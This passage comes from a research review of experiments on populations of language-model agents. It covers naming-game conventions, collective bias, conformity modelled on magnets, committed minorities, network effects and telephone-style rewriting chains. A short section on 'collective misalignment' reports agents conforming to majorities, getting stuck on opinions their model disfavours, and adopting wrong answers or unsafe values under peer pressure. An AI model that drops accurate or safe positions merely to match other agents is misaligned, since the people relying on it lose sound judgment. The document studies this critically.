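Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network. In centralised networks it also made groups settle much faster, because each cluster soon agreed on its own letter and its members remembered many interactions that supported the choice. Agents that linked different clusters succeeded less often than their peers because they kept receiving conflicting signals, and a longer memory preserved more of them. Since clusters can settle on different letters, a high rate of success between neighbours doesn't show that the whole group agrees. The same model, with no initial preference, can produce one convention or several depending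 on which agents meet and how much they remember.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested which rule best describes the agents' choices. Suppose that, with ten letters to choose from, an agent says Q and its partner says M. An agent guided by its own rewards learns that Q lost points but has no reason to prefer M to the eight other letters. An agent guided by beliefs about its partners expects them to say M again, so it switches to M. With only two letters, this case wouldn't distinguish the rules, because an agent that leaves Q must choose M. With ten letters, the belief-based rule, known as fictitious play, fitted the agents' choices better at every length of memory.

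Models from different companies seem to share much of this behaviour. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 histories from their runs to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini matched Gemini in 94.2%, compared with 10% expected by chance. However, the bias in Llama 3.1 arose mainly from one ambiguous kind of history, so models that agree 95% of the time might still lead their groups to different letters.

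The form of an agent's memory matters as well as its length. In Talebirad, Redman and colleagues' *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two agents had to invent a code for eight objects so that one of them, the receiver, could pick the right object out of four. When each agent saw only its last 20 rounds, the receiver was right 66% of the time towards the end. When the agents could also keep a list of conventions, accuracy was 53%, because outdated and contradictory entries accumulated in the list. Each condition had only three runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

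De Nobili and colleagues looked more closely at the hearer's decision in their version of the naming game. In the prompt, they list the hearer's words and ask the model whether to add the new one. If it answers yes, both agents drop all their other words. As before, *p* is the probability of accepting a known word and *q* that of wrongly accepting an unknown one. The researchers measured both probabilities in groups of 150 agents while varying the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

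- **Mistral 7B** almost always accepted known words and rarely accepted unknown ones. Temperature made no difference to how long its groups took to agree.
- **Llama 3.1 8B** accepted nearly all known words at the lowest temperature, but only about 55% at the highest, where it also accepted up to half of the unknown words early on. Its groups took about four times as long to agree at the highest temperature as at the lowest.
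- **Phi-3 14B** almost never accepted unknown words, but it also rejected many known ones. Its *p* fell from about 0.75 at the lowest temperature to 0.30 at the highest.

Phi-3's groups agreed at the highest temperature even though the model fell just short of the theoretical threshold for agreement, 3*p* − 2*q* > 1. Its *p* was 0.30, so 3*p* was only 0.9. De Nobili and colleagues suggest that the threshold is sharp only in much larger populations. The model's groups had more trouble at the lowest temperature, where *p* was highest. At that temperature, agents accumulated more than 30 words each and still hadn't agreed after 175,000 meetings, despite the paper's general statement that groups always reach consensus.

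The wording of the question may explain some of Phi-3's behaviour. A hearer that already has a word could sensibly answer that it doesn't need to add it, and the experiment would count this as rejecting a known word. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could change the rates, but they didn't test any.

As groups grew from 50 to 150 agents, the number of meetings they needed to settle on a shared name rose roughly as *N*^1.61 for Llama, *N*^1.28 for Mistral and *N*^1.59 for Phi-3, where *N* is the number of agents and the exponents have errors of 0.13 to 0.47. The exponents are broadly compatible with the classical *N*^1.5, but the range of group sizes is too narrow to establish a scaling law.

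### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the 2025 experiment. One concerns the classical rule that two agents who agree on a word forget all others. They found this rule in the study's code (NG_module.py) and argued that it makes agreement trivial, because an agent that keeps only the word that has just worked will say that word again.

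The rule does not appear to affect the language-model agents. According to the notes in cjbarrie's *AI-norms*, a copy of the study's code, NG_module.py is one of two scripts that generate data for the theoretical model. The notes link the language-model agents to a separate script, run_API.py. The published prompt lists all the available letters and the agent's recent meetings, including failures, but no shortened list of words.

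The results also count against the objection. When the researchers started Llama 3.1 groups with only Q in memory, the groups abandoned Q for M without outside intervention. They could not have done so if the code had limited each agent to the one word it had left. Oddly, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) don't point this out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, where they defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game.

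Agents that always repeat a success don't necessarily reach agreement either. Suppose that they also copy their partner after every failure, as Llama 3.1 nearly always does after its first meeting. When an agent that says Q meets one that says M, they swap letters. The number of agents ready to say each letter stays the same, so the group never gets closer to agreement. To agree, agents must sometimes break this rule, for example by keeping a letter that most of their partners have used even after one failure. A longer memory allows them to do this, and the table for the third meeting already contains some cases.

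Barrie and Törnberg also object that the models may have learned from their training data how such games turn out. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would converge globally. Most of the models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted the long-run outcome. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that nobody can tell from the agents' behaviour whether they are organising themselves or reproducing published results. They doubt that disguising the game would help and suggest inventing one that no model could have encountered in training.

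In their reply, Ashery and colleagues point out that research on the naming game deals with populations, while the models' answers described a game between two players. They asked each model five times whether it was facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was that the game had two players. The recommended strategy would also fail in a group. If every agent stuck forever to the first letter that succeeded for it, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree.

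This is a good argument against the idea that the models carry out a remembered plan for reaching group agreement, but they could still remember how to make individual choices. Matching a partner's last choice is common advice for coordination games, and a model could have learned it from a textbook or from stories about people adjusting to one another.

Ashery and colleagues also cite the spontaneous switch from Q to M and the ability of a committed minority, a few agents that always use another letter, to overturn an established choice. Neither would happen if the models were following a script to use one particular letter or to keep an established one. But Barrie and Törnberg didn't claim that the models had memorised a particular letter, and a model could also have learned from text it read to adapt to its partners.

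Collective bias is harder to explain as recall. Textbooks don't contain advice to choose M over Q after two failures, and the favoured letters differ between models. The bias must still come from training in some way, perhaps from how often letters appear together in text, but not from knowledge of published experiments.

If Barrie and Törnberg are right about recall, the agreement depends just as much on training, because the rule that produces it would come straight from the training data. Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if local interactions produce it without central coordination, so it doesn't matter for this definition where the agents learned to respond to their partners. The objection matters more for the claim that agents and people behave alike for the same reasons.

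### Changing what pays

A model may recognise a game and still respond to the incentives it is given. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* by changing the payoffs of well-known games so that the familiar behaviour was no longer rewarded. The study, from August 2026, covers 12 openly available models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

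The ultimatum game gives the clearest results. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, so the responder gains by accepting any positive offer, though people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered game, the responder gets 40 points after a rejection, so they do better by rejecting any offer below 40.

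Bin Tareaf presented responders with fixed offers from 10 to 50 points. In the altered game, only one of the 12 models, R1-Distill, used the threshold that earned the most points, which was 40. R1-Distill, the only model trained to reason at length, rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted those of 40 or more. Two other models moved their thresholds part of the way towards 40, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game but acquired one near 30 in the altered game, close to the usual human value. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

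Models' behaviour in other games also seemed to come from memory. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can exploit each other's trust in the last round without fear of retaliation. When Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was always best, Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds. However, a model's ability to name a game when asked didn't predict its behaviour in any of the games, which weakens Barrie and Törnberg's inference from recognition to recall. Ashery and colleagues had chosen a game with equivalent options partly to avoid the problem of recall. In their informal tests of the ultimatum game in early 2024, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

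The benchmark's naming game closely resembles the 2025 experiment, with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five meetings. Conventions formed in ten of the 12 models. Six models reached one after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. Bin Tareaf kept detailed records for five of these six, and in all five, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 meetings.

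This instant agreement could have come from recall or from the order of the names, which was the same for every agent. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own order. The five models took 75 to 129 meetings to agree, but they still settled on the same name as before. Qwen2.5-7B agents agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. The agents apparently shared a preference for the name itself, and the common order had made agreement easier.

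This route to a convention differs from the one Ashery and colleagues found with Q and M. When a group's members prefer the same name from the start, they have little to negotiate, and their convention is anchored in the narrow sense, like the agreement on "A" in the 2025 experiment. Without first testing the members alone, researchers can't tell from a group's agreement which route it took.

Even with shuffled lists, the models agreed 2 to 28 times faster than the classical naming game, which took a median of 2,076 meetings in Bin Tareaf's simulations. That baseline seems slow, because the classical game should need only a few times *N*^1.5 meetings, and *N*^1.5 is about 118 for 24 agents. Ashery and colleagues also simulated the classical game with 24 agents and ten names, and found that it followed much the same course as their language-model groups. Some of the models' apparent speed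 advantage may therefore come from how Bin Tareaf set up the classical game.

Bin Tareaf also rewarded agents for choosing different names, and reports that this did not reverse the finding that conventions form. In the benchmark, this counts as a sign of robustness, and convention formation is the only finding graded "robust". But matching loses points in this version of the game, so agents that keep matching are neither doing it for the reward nor solving the problem the game sets. They may be repeating a familiar pattern or sticking to a name they all prefer.

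Small changes to the prompt could also determine whether a convention formed. Phi-3 agents formed one in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, but in none when the same description appeared as a table. Agents running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 never formed one in the standard version of the game, but always did when the prompt described them as self-interested. A model's behavior with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior with another.

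Comparisons with people gave mixed results. Conventions always formed in the human experiments that Bin Tareaf used for comparison. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, eight of 11 models began with contributions close to the human average, but none was close by the last round. People usually give less as the game goes on, whereas seven of the 11 models gave more. Letting players pay to punish one another raised contributions in the human experiment but lowered them in four of the nine models with enough data.

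All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and the one reasoning model was also the one that followed the incentives in the ultimatum game. Larger models trained to reason may therefore respond better to changed payoffs. The 2025 finding that agents can agree on a name without a shared initial preference still holds despite the objections, as does the finding of collective bias, at least for the Llama models. It is less certain whether those agents were trying to earn points, because Ashery and colleagues always rewarded matching. Repeating their experiment with names that lone agents choose equally often, but rewarding agents for choosing different names from each other, would help settle this.

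## Conformity, group size and the overturning of settled choices

Most of the groups described so far had a few dozen agents that met in pairs, and nobody interfered with them. Researchers have since varied the size of the group, shown every agent what all the others think, and added agents that never change their choice. In all these experiments, groups sometimes settle on something their members wouldn't choose alone. Some groups also keep a choice after the pressure that produced it is gone.

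### Groups of different sizes

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the naming game with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young". They recorded each model's responses to all 1,365 memories an agent could have, including incomplete ones, and used these tables to simulate the groups instead of running the model at every meeting. The four models were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

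The researchers first ran 1,000 games for each model and word pair in groups of 24. With both Llama and GPT-4o, interaction amplified, created or reversed a preference, depending on the word pair. Lone agents preferred "Mexican" to "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" more often than lone agents chose it. Lone agents were within a percentage point of an even split between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African". Lone agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but most groups settled on "gay".

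To see how much a simple preference could explain, Flint and colleagues also simulated the classical naming game with agents whose preference for one word stayed the same regardless of their history. Phi-4 groups came closest to the simulation's predictions but still differed greatly from them for five of the eleven word pairs. With "her" and "his", lone agents behaved almost identically in all four models, but Phi-4 and QwQ groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

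The favoured word wins more often in larger groups. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, and in 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the groups grew. The group size needed to make the result certain varies widely. Two Llama agents were enough for "short" and "tall", while QwQ groups needed about 10,000 agents for "Black" and "White". Size can also change which word wins. Llama groups reversed the preference for "straight" only when they had at least six members.

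### Why large groups are predictable

If 24 agents with no preference each choose between two words, the share choosing one word will typically differ from 50% by about 10 percentage points. Among 10,000 agents, the typical difference is half a percentage point. A small group can therefore quickly settle on whichever word was lucky at the start. In a large group, neither word gains much of a lead by chance, so the agents' uneven responses to particular histories have time to push every run toward the same word.

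Flint and colleagues describe a very large group with a mean-field equation, which treats every agent as meeting a random sample of the whole population:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* will have memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The term −*x*ₖ removes the agents whose memory *k* changes after another meeting. For every possible pair of memories, the double sum adds the agents that end up with memory *k*. All the probabilities follow from the recorded responses. For example, if an agent says "African" 70% of the time and its partner says it 60% of the time, both will say it in 42% of their meetings. After such a meeting, the agent remembers a success with "African" and forgets its oldest meeting if its memory is full.

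The equation is deterministic and every game starts with empty memories, so a very large group follows the same path each time. The path usually ends in agreement. For some word pairs, only agreement on the favoured word is stable, meaning that the group returns to it after a small disturbance. For others, agreement on either word is stable, but a group starting from empty memories always moves towards the favoured one. Llama had two exceptions, the pairs "less"/"more" and "old"/"young". The equation predicts a lasting mixture of words for these pairs, and large simulated groups never agreed on one.

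Like the earlier agreement on M, the created and reversed preferences pass the wide test of anchoring but not the narrow one. Flint and colleagues checked the simulations against groups in which a running model made every choice. For the three combinations of model and word pair they checked, the results matched closely across group sizes, though a good match was to be expected in such a simple game.

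### Agents that can see everyone's opinion

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching their partner, but agents also follow majorities without such an incentive. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes agents that converged on one of two meaningless options with no reward for agreeing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied the same tendency in opinions. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions. Most pairs were political, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels, but they also included cats versus dogs.

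In the main experiments, a program repeatedly picks one of 50 agents at random, shows it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' current opinions, and asks which of the two opinions it wants to support. The agent has no memory and sees neither its own current opinion nor any arguments.

Call the two opinions A and B. De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group by *m*, the number of A-supporters minus the number of B-supporters, divided by the size of the group. If everyone supports A, *m* is 1. If everyone supports B, it is −1, and an even split gives 0. For almost all models and opinion pairs, the probability that an agent chooses A closely follows

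*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, so the probability rises from 0 to 1 as support for A grows. The parameter β measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values even a slim majority nearly determines its choice. The term *h* is the model's built-in bias, which is positive if the model leans towards A. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when *m* = −*h*, so with a bias of 0.2, the two are equally likely when A has only 40% support.

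The formula comes from the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of all the others. In the magnet, a high β corresponds to a low temperature and *h* to an external magnetic field. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) also uses statistical physics to separate conformity from built-in bias, but with agents on a square grid. An S-shaped curve fits many kinds of two-way choice, so a good fit is only weak evidence that groups of agents behave like magnets. Predicting from β and *h* which groups can get stuck is a harder test.

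### When a group can stay stuck against its own bias

Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. An agent's average choice is then *P* − (1 − *P*), which equals tanh(β(*m* + *h*)). The group stays where it is if the average new choice matches its current state:

*m* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)).

If β is 1 or less, this equation has only one solution, and the group always ends up on the side of its bias. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is weak, there are three solutions. Two are stable majorities, one for each opinion. The third is a tipping point between them, from which any small disturbance moves the group towards one majority or the other.

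Now suppose that the bias towards A gets stronger. The stable majority for B and the tipping point move closer together until they merge and disappear. At that moment the tanh curve only just touches the straight line *m*, so the two have the same slope. The slope of the line is 1 and the slope of the curve is β(1 − *m*²), which gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this value back into the equation gives the strongest bias at which the group can still be stuck with B:

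*h*₍limit₎ = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A group with a bias of 0.2 can stay stuck, while a group with a bias of 0.3 will return to A. The table shows why.

| Agents that currently support A | Chance that the next agent chooses A, *h* = 0.2 | Chance with *h* = 0.3 |
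|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 11.9% | 16.8% |
| 25% | 23.1% | 31.0% |
| 35% | 40.1% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.9% |

With a bias of 0.3, the chance of choosing A is higher than the current support for A in all these rows, so support keeps growing. With a bias of 0.2, the chance is lower than the current support when that support is 15% or 25%, and a group that starts at either level loses A-supporters until only about 6% are left. A group that starts above the tipping point of 28.5% moves towards nearly unanimous support for A. De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state with low support metastable, meaning it lasts a long time but a rare run of chance choices could still end it.

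In experiments, groups of agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently moved from an even split towards "gender self-identification" and away from "biological sex classification". When 70% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", some groups moved to self-identification and others didn't. When 90% started with it, virtually every group kept it. On energy, Gemma groups always returned to renewables, even when a large majority started with fossil fuels. Groups running on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B didn't get stuck on the gender question from any starting point, so the risk of getting stuck depends on the model as well as the question.

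To test the theory more widely, the researchers took 20 random opinion pairs for each model and started groups with 95% support for the opinion the model disfavoured. The calculated limit correctly separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of all pairs fell in the region where groups can get stuck, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The last two are small models from 2025 that ran with reasoning switched off or at a minimum, so the percentages may be quite different for current models.

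De Marzo and colleagues also tried five wordings of the introduction to the list of opinions. The S-shaped curve appeared with all of them, but β and *h* changed enough that the same opinion pair could fall inside the region with one wording and outside it with another. The researchers estimated the bias from agents that were reading a list of other agents' opinions, so it isn't quite the individual bias of an agent asked alone.

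That list seems to become more influential as it gets longer. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, the pull of the majority stayed the same or grew slightly, while the bias tended to weaken. Larger groups may therefore be easier to trap. This may not hold for every model. Flint and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that could see the whole group stopped reaching agreement beyond a certain size. Group size made no clear difference in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), where 80% of the agents privately objected to a policy the group was discussing. Between 55% and 65% conformed in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40. But the prompt told these agents to share their thoughts "while fitting in", which may have mattered more than group size.

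De Marzo and colleagues also found that most models leaned the same way on most questions, especially models from the same family. They attribute this to overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning. Training would then help determine which majorities a group can reach, including those that go against its bias, while the group's history determines which one it ends up with.

### Lock-in after outside pressure ends

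Outside pressure can put a group in the same position as one that starts with 90% support for the opinion it disfavours. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that always supported one opinion to groups of 50 ordinary Gemma agents, then removed them. On the gender question, 35 such agents moved the group to the opinion it disfavoured, and it stayed there after they were removed. On the choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion even after 225 such agents had been added and removed.

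The calculation above explains the difference. While the committed agents are present, they count towards the majority that everyone sees. If there are enough of them, the group's original majority becomes unstable and the group switches to the other side. The original majority becomes stable again when they leave, but by then the group has passed the tipping point, so it stays with the new one. On the energy question, the bias is so strong that only one majority is stable without committed agents, so the group returns to it after they leave.

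Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. To measure it, the researchers gradually changed the number and side of the committed agents, then reversed the process. With the same committed agents present, the group's opinion could be on either side, depending on the direction of the change. Part of this difference could arise because the agents had too little time to respond. The researchers allowed 50 updating steps after each change, and if a step means one agent's update, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each agent had responded only about once before the next measurement. The groups that stayed stuck after all the committed agents had left are better evidence of lock-in.

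The agents had no memory. The only record of the group's past was the list of current opinions, which each agent read and then helped to maintain, so examining the agents individually wouldn't reveal that past.

### How large a committed minority must be

Ashery and colleagues tested whether a committed minority could overturn a name a group had already settled on. They filled every agent's memory with successes for one letter, then introduced agents that always said the other. In earlier theoretical models, the minority needed to make up between 10% and 40% of the group, and in an experiment with people it needed to make up 25%.

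| Model | Size of group | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M | To replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

New groups favoured the letter M in all four models. M was harder to replace than Q in the three Llama models, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even with no committed agents. In Claude groups, which had the weakest collective bias, the two letters were equally hard to replace. The 67% for Llama 2 is a majority. With too few committed agents, the group settled into a mixed state in which those agents kept using their own letter.

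The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and the researchers ran only three trials per condition, compared with ten for the other models. For the other models, the committed agents had to succeed within 30 rounds, so a smaller committed group might have succeeded with more time.

A model therefore has no single tipping point, because the threshold depends on both the established convention and its alternative. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found even greater asymmetry with words for emotions. In groups running on a DeepSeek model, 3% of the agents could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. The threshold varied with group size in small groups and settled at a fixed value in large ones.

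Ashery and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how readily agents try the other name once they have a few examples of it in memory. Researchers can also measure this response in single agents. A committed minority may force a group to adopt a word it would never have chosen, but how large the minority must be still follows from the model's dispositions.

### What the network changes

In the experiments above, any agent could meet any other or see all the others' opinions. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, published in October 2026, Passaro and colleagues used the response tables that Flint and colleagues had extracted to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents in networks. In one network, every agent had four neighbours. In another, the number of neighbours was very unequal, with a few highly connected hubs. They also tested a network between these two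 and a group in which everyone could meet everyone.

The network mainly affected how quickly groups agreed, and rarely changed which word won. QwQ, GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups agreed fastest when everyone could meet, and QwQ groups took up to 12 times as long when each agent had four neighbours. Llama groups showed no consistent order of speed across networks. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 favoured the same word in every network. The two exceptions were both GPT-4o pairs. When everyone could meet, "tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5% of runs, but with four neighbours each, "short" won in at least 94.5%. These reversals became stronger in larger groups, so chance doesn't explain them.

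A network can also determine whether a group agrees at all. Groups of 1,000 or more Llama agents never settled on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues kept four neighbours per agent but reshuffled them before every meeting, agreement disappeared, so the agents needed to keep meeting the same partners. Groups choosing between the other troublesome pair, "less" and "more", almost never agreed in any network.

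These results complicate the wide test of anchoring. The model and its responses are the same in every network, but a forecast that assumes any two agents can meet would get the GPT-4o reversals wrong. Forecasting them requires knowing which agents meet as well as how each one responds.

Committed agents generally had more influence if they had more connections. In the most unequal network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they were the hubs, 16% when they had random positions and 35% when they were the least connected. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, randomly placed minorities needed to be larger when everyone could meet than in any of the other networks. With Phi-4, the median minority needed to replace the favoured word was 29% when everyone could meet and 13% when each agent had four neighbours. Safety tests in which everyone can meet may therefore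 make a convention seem harder to overturn than it would be in use. Llama was again an exception, since its favoured words were easiest to replace when everyone could meet.

### What "misalignment" means in these studies

Both Flint and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues describe their results as "collective misalignment". In AI safety, misalignment usually means that a system's behaviour departs from what people intend or value, but here the term is narrower. Flint and colleagues apply it to a mismatch between what agents prefer alone and what their group settles on. City St George's, the university where two of the researchers work, says in a statement about the study that the bias is internal to the coordination task and is not a departure from human values. De Marzo and colleagues compare a group's opinion with the one it would have reached from an even split.

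By this standard, a group that gets stuck on dogs when its model leans towards cats is misaligned. A Gemma group that settles on "biological sex classification" is also misaligned, although people disagree about that question and a model's leaning doesn't resolve it. The standard would also count a group as aligned if it returned to a harmful opinion that its model favoured. Both studies measure drift in this report's narrow sense.

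De Marzo and colleagues go further in their discussion and write that a group pushed past its tipping point would systematically deviate from human values. Their experiments don't establish this in general. It would fairly describe a group that got stuck on climate change scepticism, a position in one of the 100 pairs, because that position contradicts the evidence. But the figures of 60% and 30% don't distinguish such cases from matters of taste or political disagreement.

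The theory also offers some reassurance, since groups are hardest to trap where their model has a strong bias. If fine-tuning gives models a strong enough aversion to seriously harmful acts, a majority may not be able to keep them committing such acts. Experiments with other pairs of opinions or words can't settle whether this is true. However, Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that peer pressure can lead agents to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values, so individual training doesn't always protect them.

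### What a choice between two options leaves out

Some of the apparent conformity may come from the lack of alternatives. An agent in these experiments can't propose a compromise or say that both sides have a point. When an agent in De Marzo and colleagues' study gave an answer that matched neither opinion, the program discarded it and kept the agent's previous opinion, so an agent that refused to take sides would still have counted as supporting one. Flint and colleagues considered only the probabilities of the two permitted words, so their tables don't show any tendency to answer in another way. They also asked the model to predict what "Player 1" would do, partly to avoid setting off its safety training. A group's agreement on "gay" or "African" is therefore not evidence of an attitude towards the people these words describe.

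A committed minority also has an advantage when there are only two options, because an agent that abandons the majority has to join the minority. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports a different result for opinions that can vary by degree. When 10% of the agents never changed their position, the group's average opinion moved by at most 0.15, but fewer runs ended in consensus. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the share that did fell from 90.7% to 16.7%.

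The paper deals with opinions about claims that are true or false, so despite its title, it doesn't contradict Passaro and colleagues' finding that networks matter for naming games. In four of the eight models tested, groups reliably became confident of false claims no matter how the researchers connected the agents. This happened with the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 but not the 3-billion-weight version, so using a larger model didn't prevent it. The paper attributes the outcome to each model's tendency to move in a certain direction, which suggests anchoring in the wide sense.

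Agents that exchange written messages can also persuade one another with arguments. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied over 10,000 communities of agents that discussed mathematics questions and political statements. A model from statistical physics predicted how individual agents would change their minds, given only their initial opinions, and it also worked for networks it hadn't been fitted to. Discussion made the groups more accurate on mathematics because agents with the right answer influenced others the most. On political statements, discussion often moved groups toward the political right.

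Erica Coppolillo and colleagues gave agents the same stance on a divisive topic and asked them to develop it in conversation, according to a summary by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. The agents often moved away from that stance, frequently towards liberal positions. Conformity to a majority can't explain this, because all the agents started out in agreement. Tests of single models didn't detect the bias, so forecasting it would probably require measuring how a model responds to a developing conversation, and not just to a list of who supports what.

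## Texts and artificial languages passed down chains of models

In a transmission chain, one agent receives a text, rewrites it according to an instruction and passes the result to the next agent, which gets the same instruction and no other information, as in the children's game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 to study people. Agents in a chain don't earn points for matching a partner, as they do in the naming game, and can't see what everyone else thinks, as they can in the opinion experiments. With no rewards and every text passed on, there is no selection, so only the rewriting term of the Price equation remains. If texts change steadily in one direction, the cause must be the model or the instruction. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) therefore keeps the instruction constant throughout each chain, so that any pattern must come from repeating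 the same process.

### Fifty rewritings of a text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. They started from 20 human-written texts (five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments). The agents in each chain had one of three tasks: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write an original text inspired by it, or to continue it. The researchers ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, task and text, for a total of 1,800 chains and 90,000 generated texts.

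Software scored every text on four properties. Toxicity is the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 to 1. Difficulty is roughly the years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters.

One starting text was an angry comment in which a Vietnam veteran calls somebody an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 successive rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the writer was still ending the friendship for much the same reasons, but without the insults. The chain in which agents took inspiration from each text ended with an appeal for empathy and authentic relationships, and the chain in which they continued each text ended with a tribute to a dead friend whose "legacy of kindness and love" would live on.

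Toxicity fell to almost zero within a few steps. The other properties depended more on the task and the model. Rephrasing largely preserved the mix of positive and negative texts, while the two freer tasks made texts more positive. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model, but longer with Mixtral and GPT-4o mini. Some Mistral chains broke down during the continuation task. In one, a text about making Chinese chess accessible went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single step, and by step 45 it was little more than hashtags with short descriptions. The researchers removed such hashtags before the main analysis.

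A model's first rewriting was often a poor predictor of later ones. For most combinations of property, model and task, scores after many steps differed significantly from scores after one. The ranking of models could also change. When agents took inspiration from the texts they received, Mistral's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama model's after one step, but after nine steps the Llama model's were much less toxic.

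An invented example shows how this can happen. One model turns a toxicity of *x* into 0.2*x* + 0.08, and another turns it into 0.6*x*. Starting from 0.6, four successive steps give 0.20, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.10 with the first model, and 0.36, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.08 with the second. The first model removes most of the toxicity in one step but never gets below 0.1, while the second is slower but continues towards zero. A developer who tested only one step would choose the first model, even though the second gives lower toxicity by the fourth step.

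### The position and strength of an attractor

To find out where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues plotted each text's score after 50 steps against its score at the start, and fitted a straight line:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score.

They then assumed that the same line would apply to another 50 steps. The attractor is the score that the line leaves unchanged, *I*/(1 − *s*). Its strength is 1 − *s*, the share of the distance to the attractor that a text covers in 50 steps. A strength of 0 means texts keep their differences indefinitely, and a strength of 1 means the starting score has no influence on the final one.

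Suppose the line for positivity is 0.3 + 0.4 × initial score. Then the attractor's position is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and its strength is 0.6.

| | Start | After 50 steps | After 100 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy text | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Cheerful text | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The gloomy text becomes more cheerful and the cheerful one less so. Every 50 steps, each text's score moves 60% of the remaining distance to 0.5.

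By this definition, Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of property, task and model. Attraction was strongest when agents continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it, with a difference in strength between 0.22 and 0.42 (95% credible interval). To test whether the agents' freedom to change the text explained this difference, the researchers told them to make changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". Allowing larger changes strengthened attraction for every property except length. Attraction was stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties. The results held with 100 starting texts and with five other wordings of each task.

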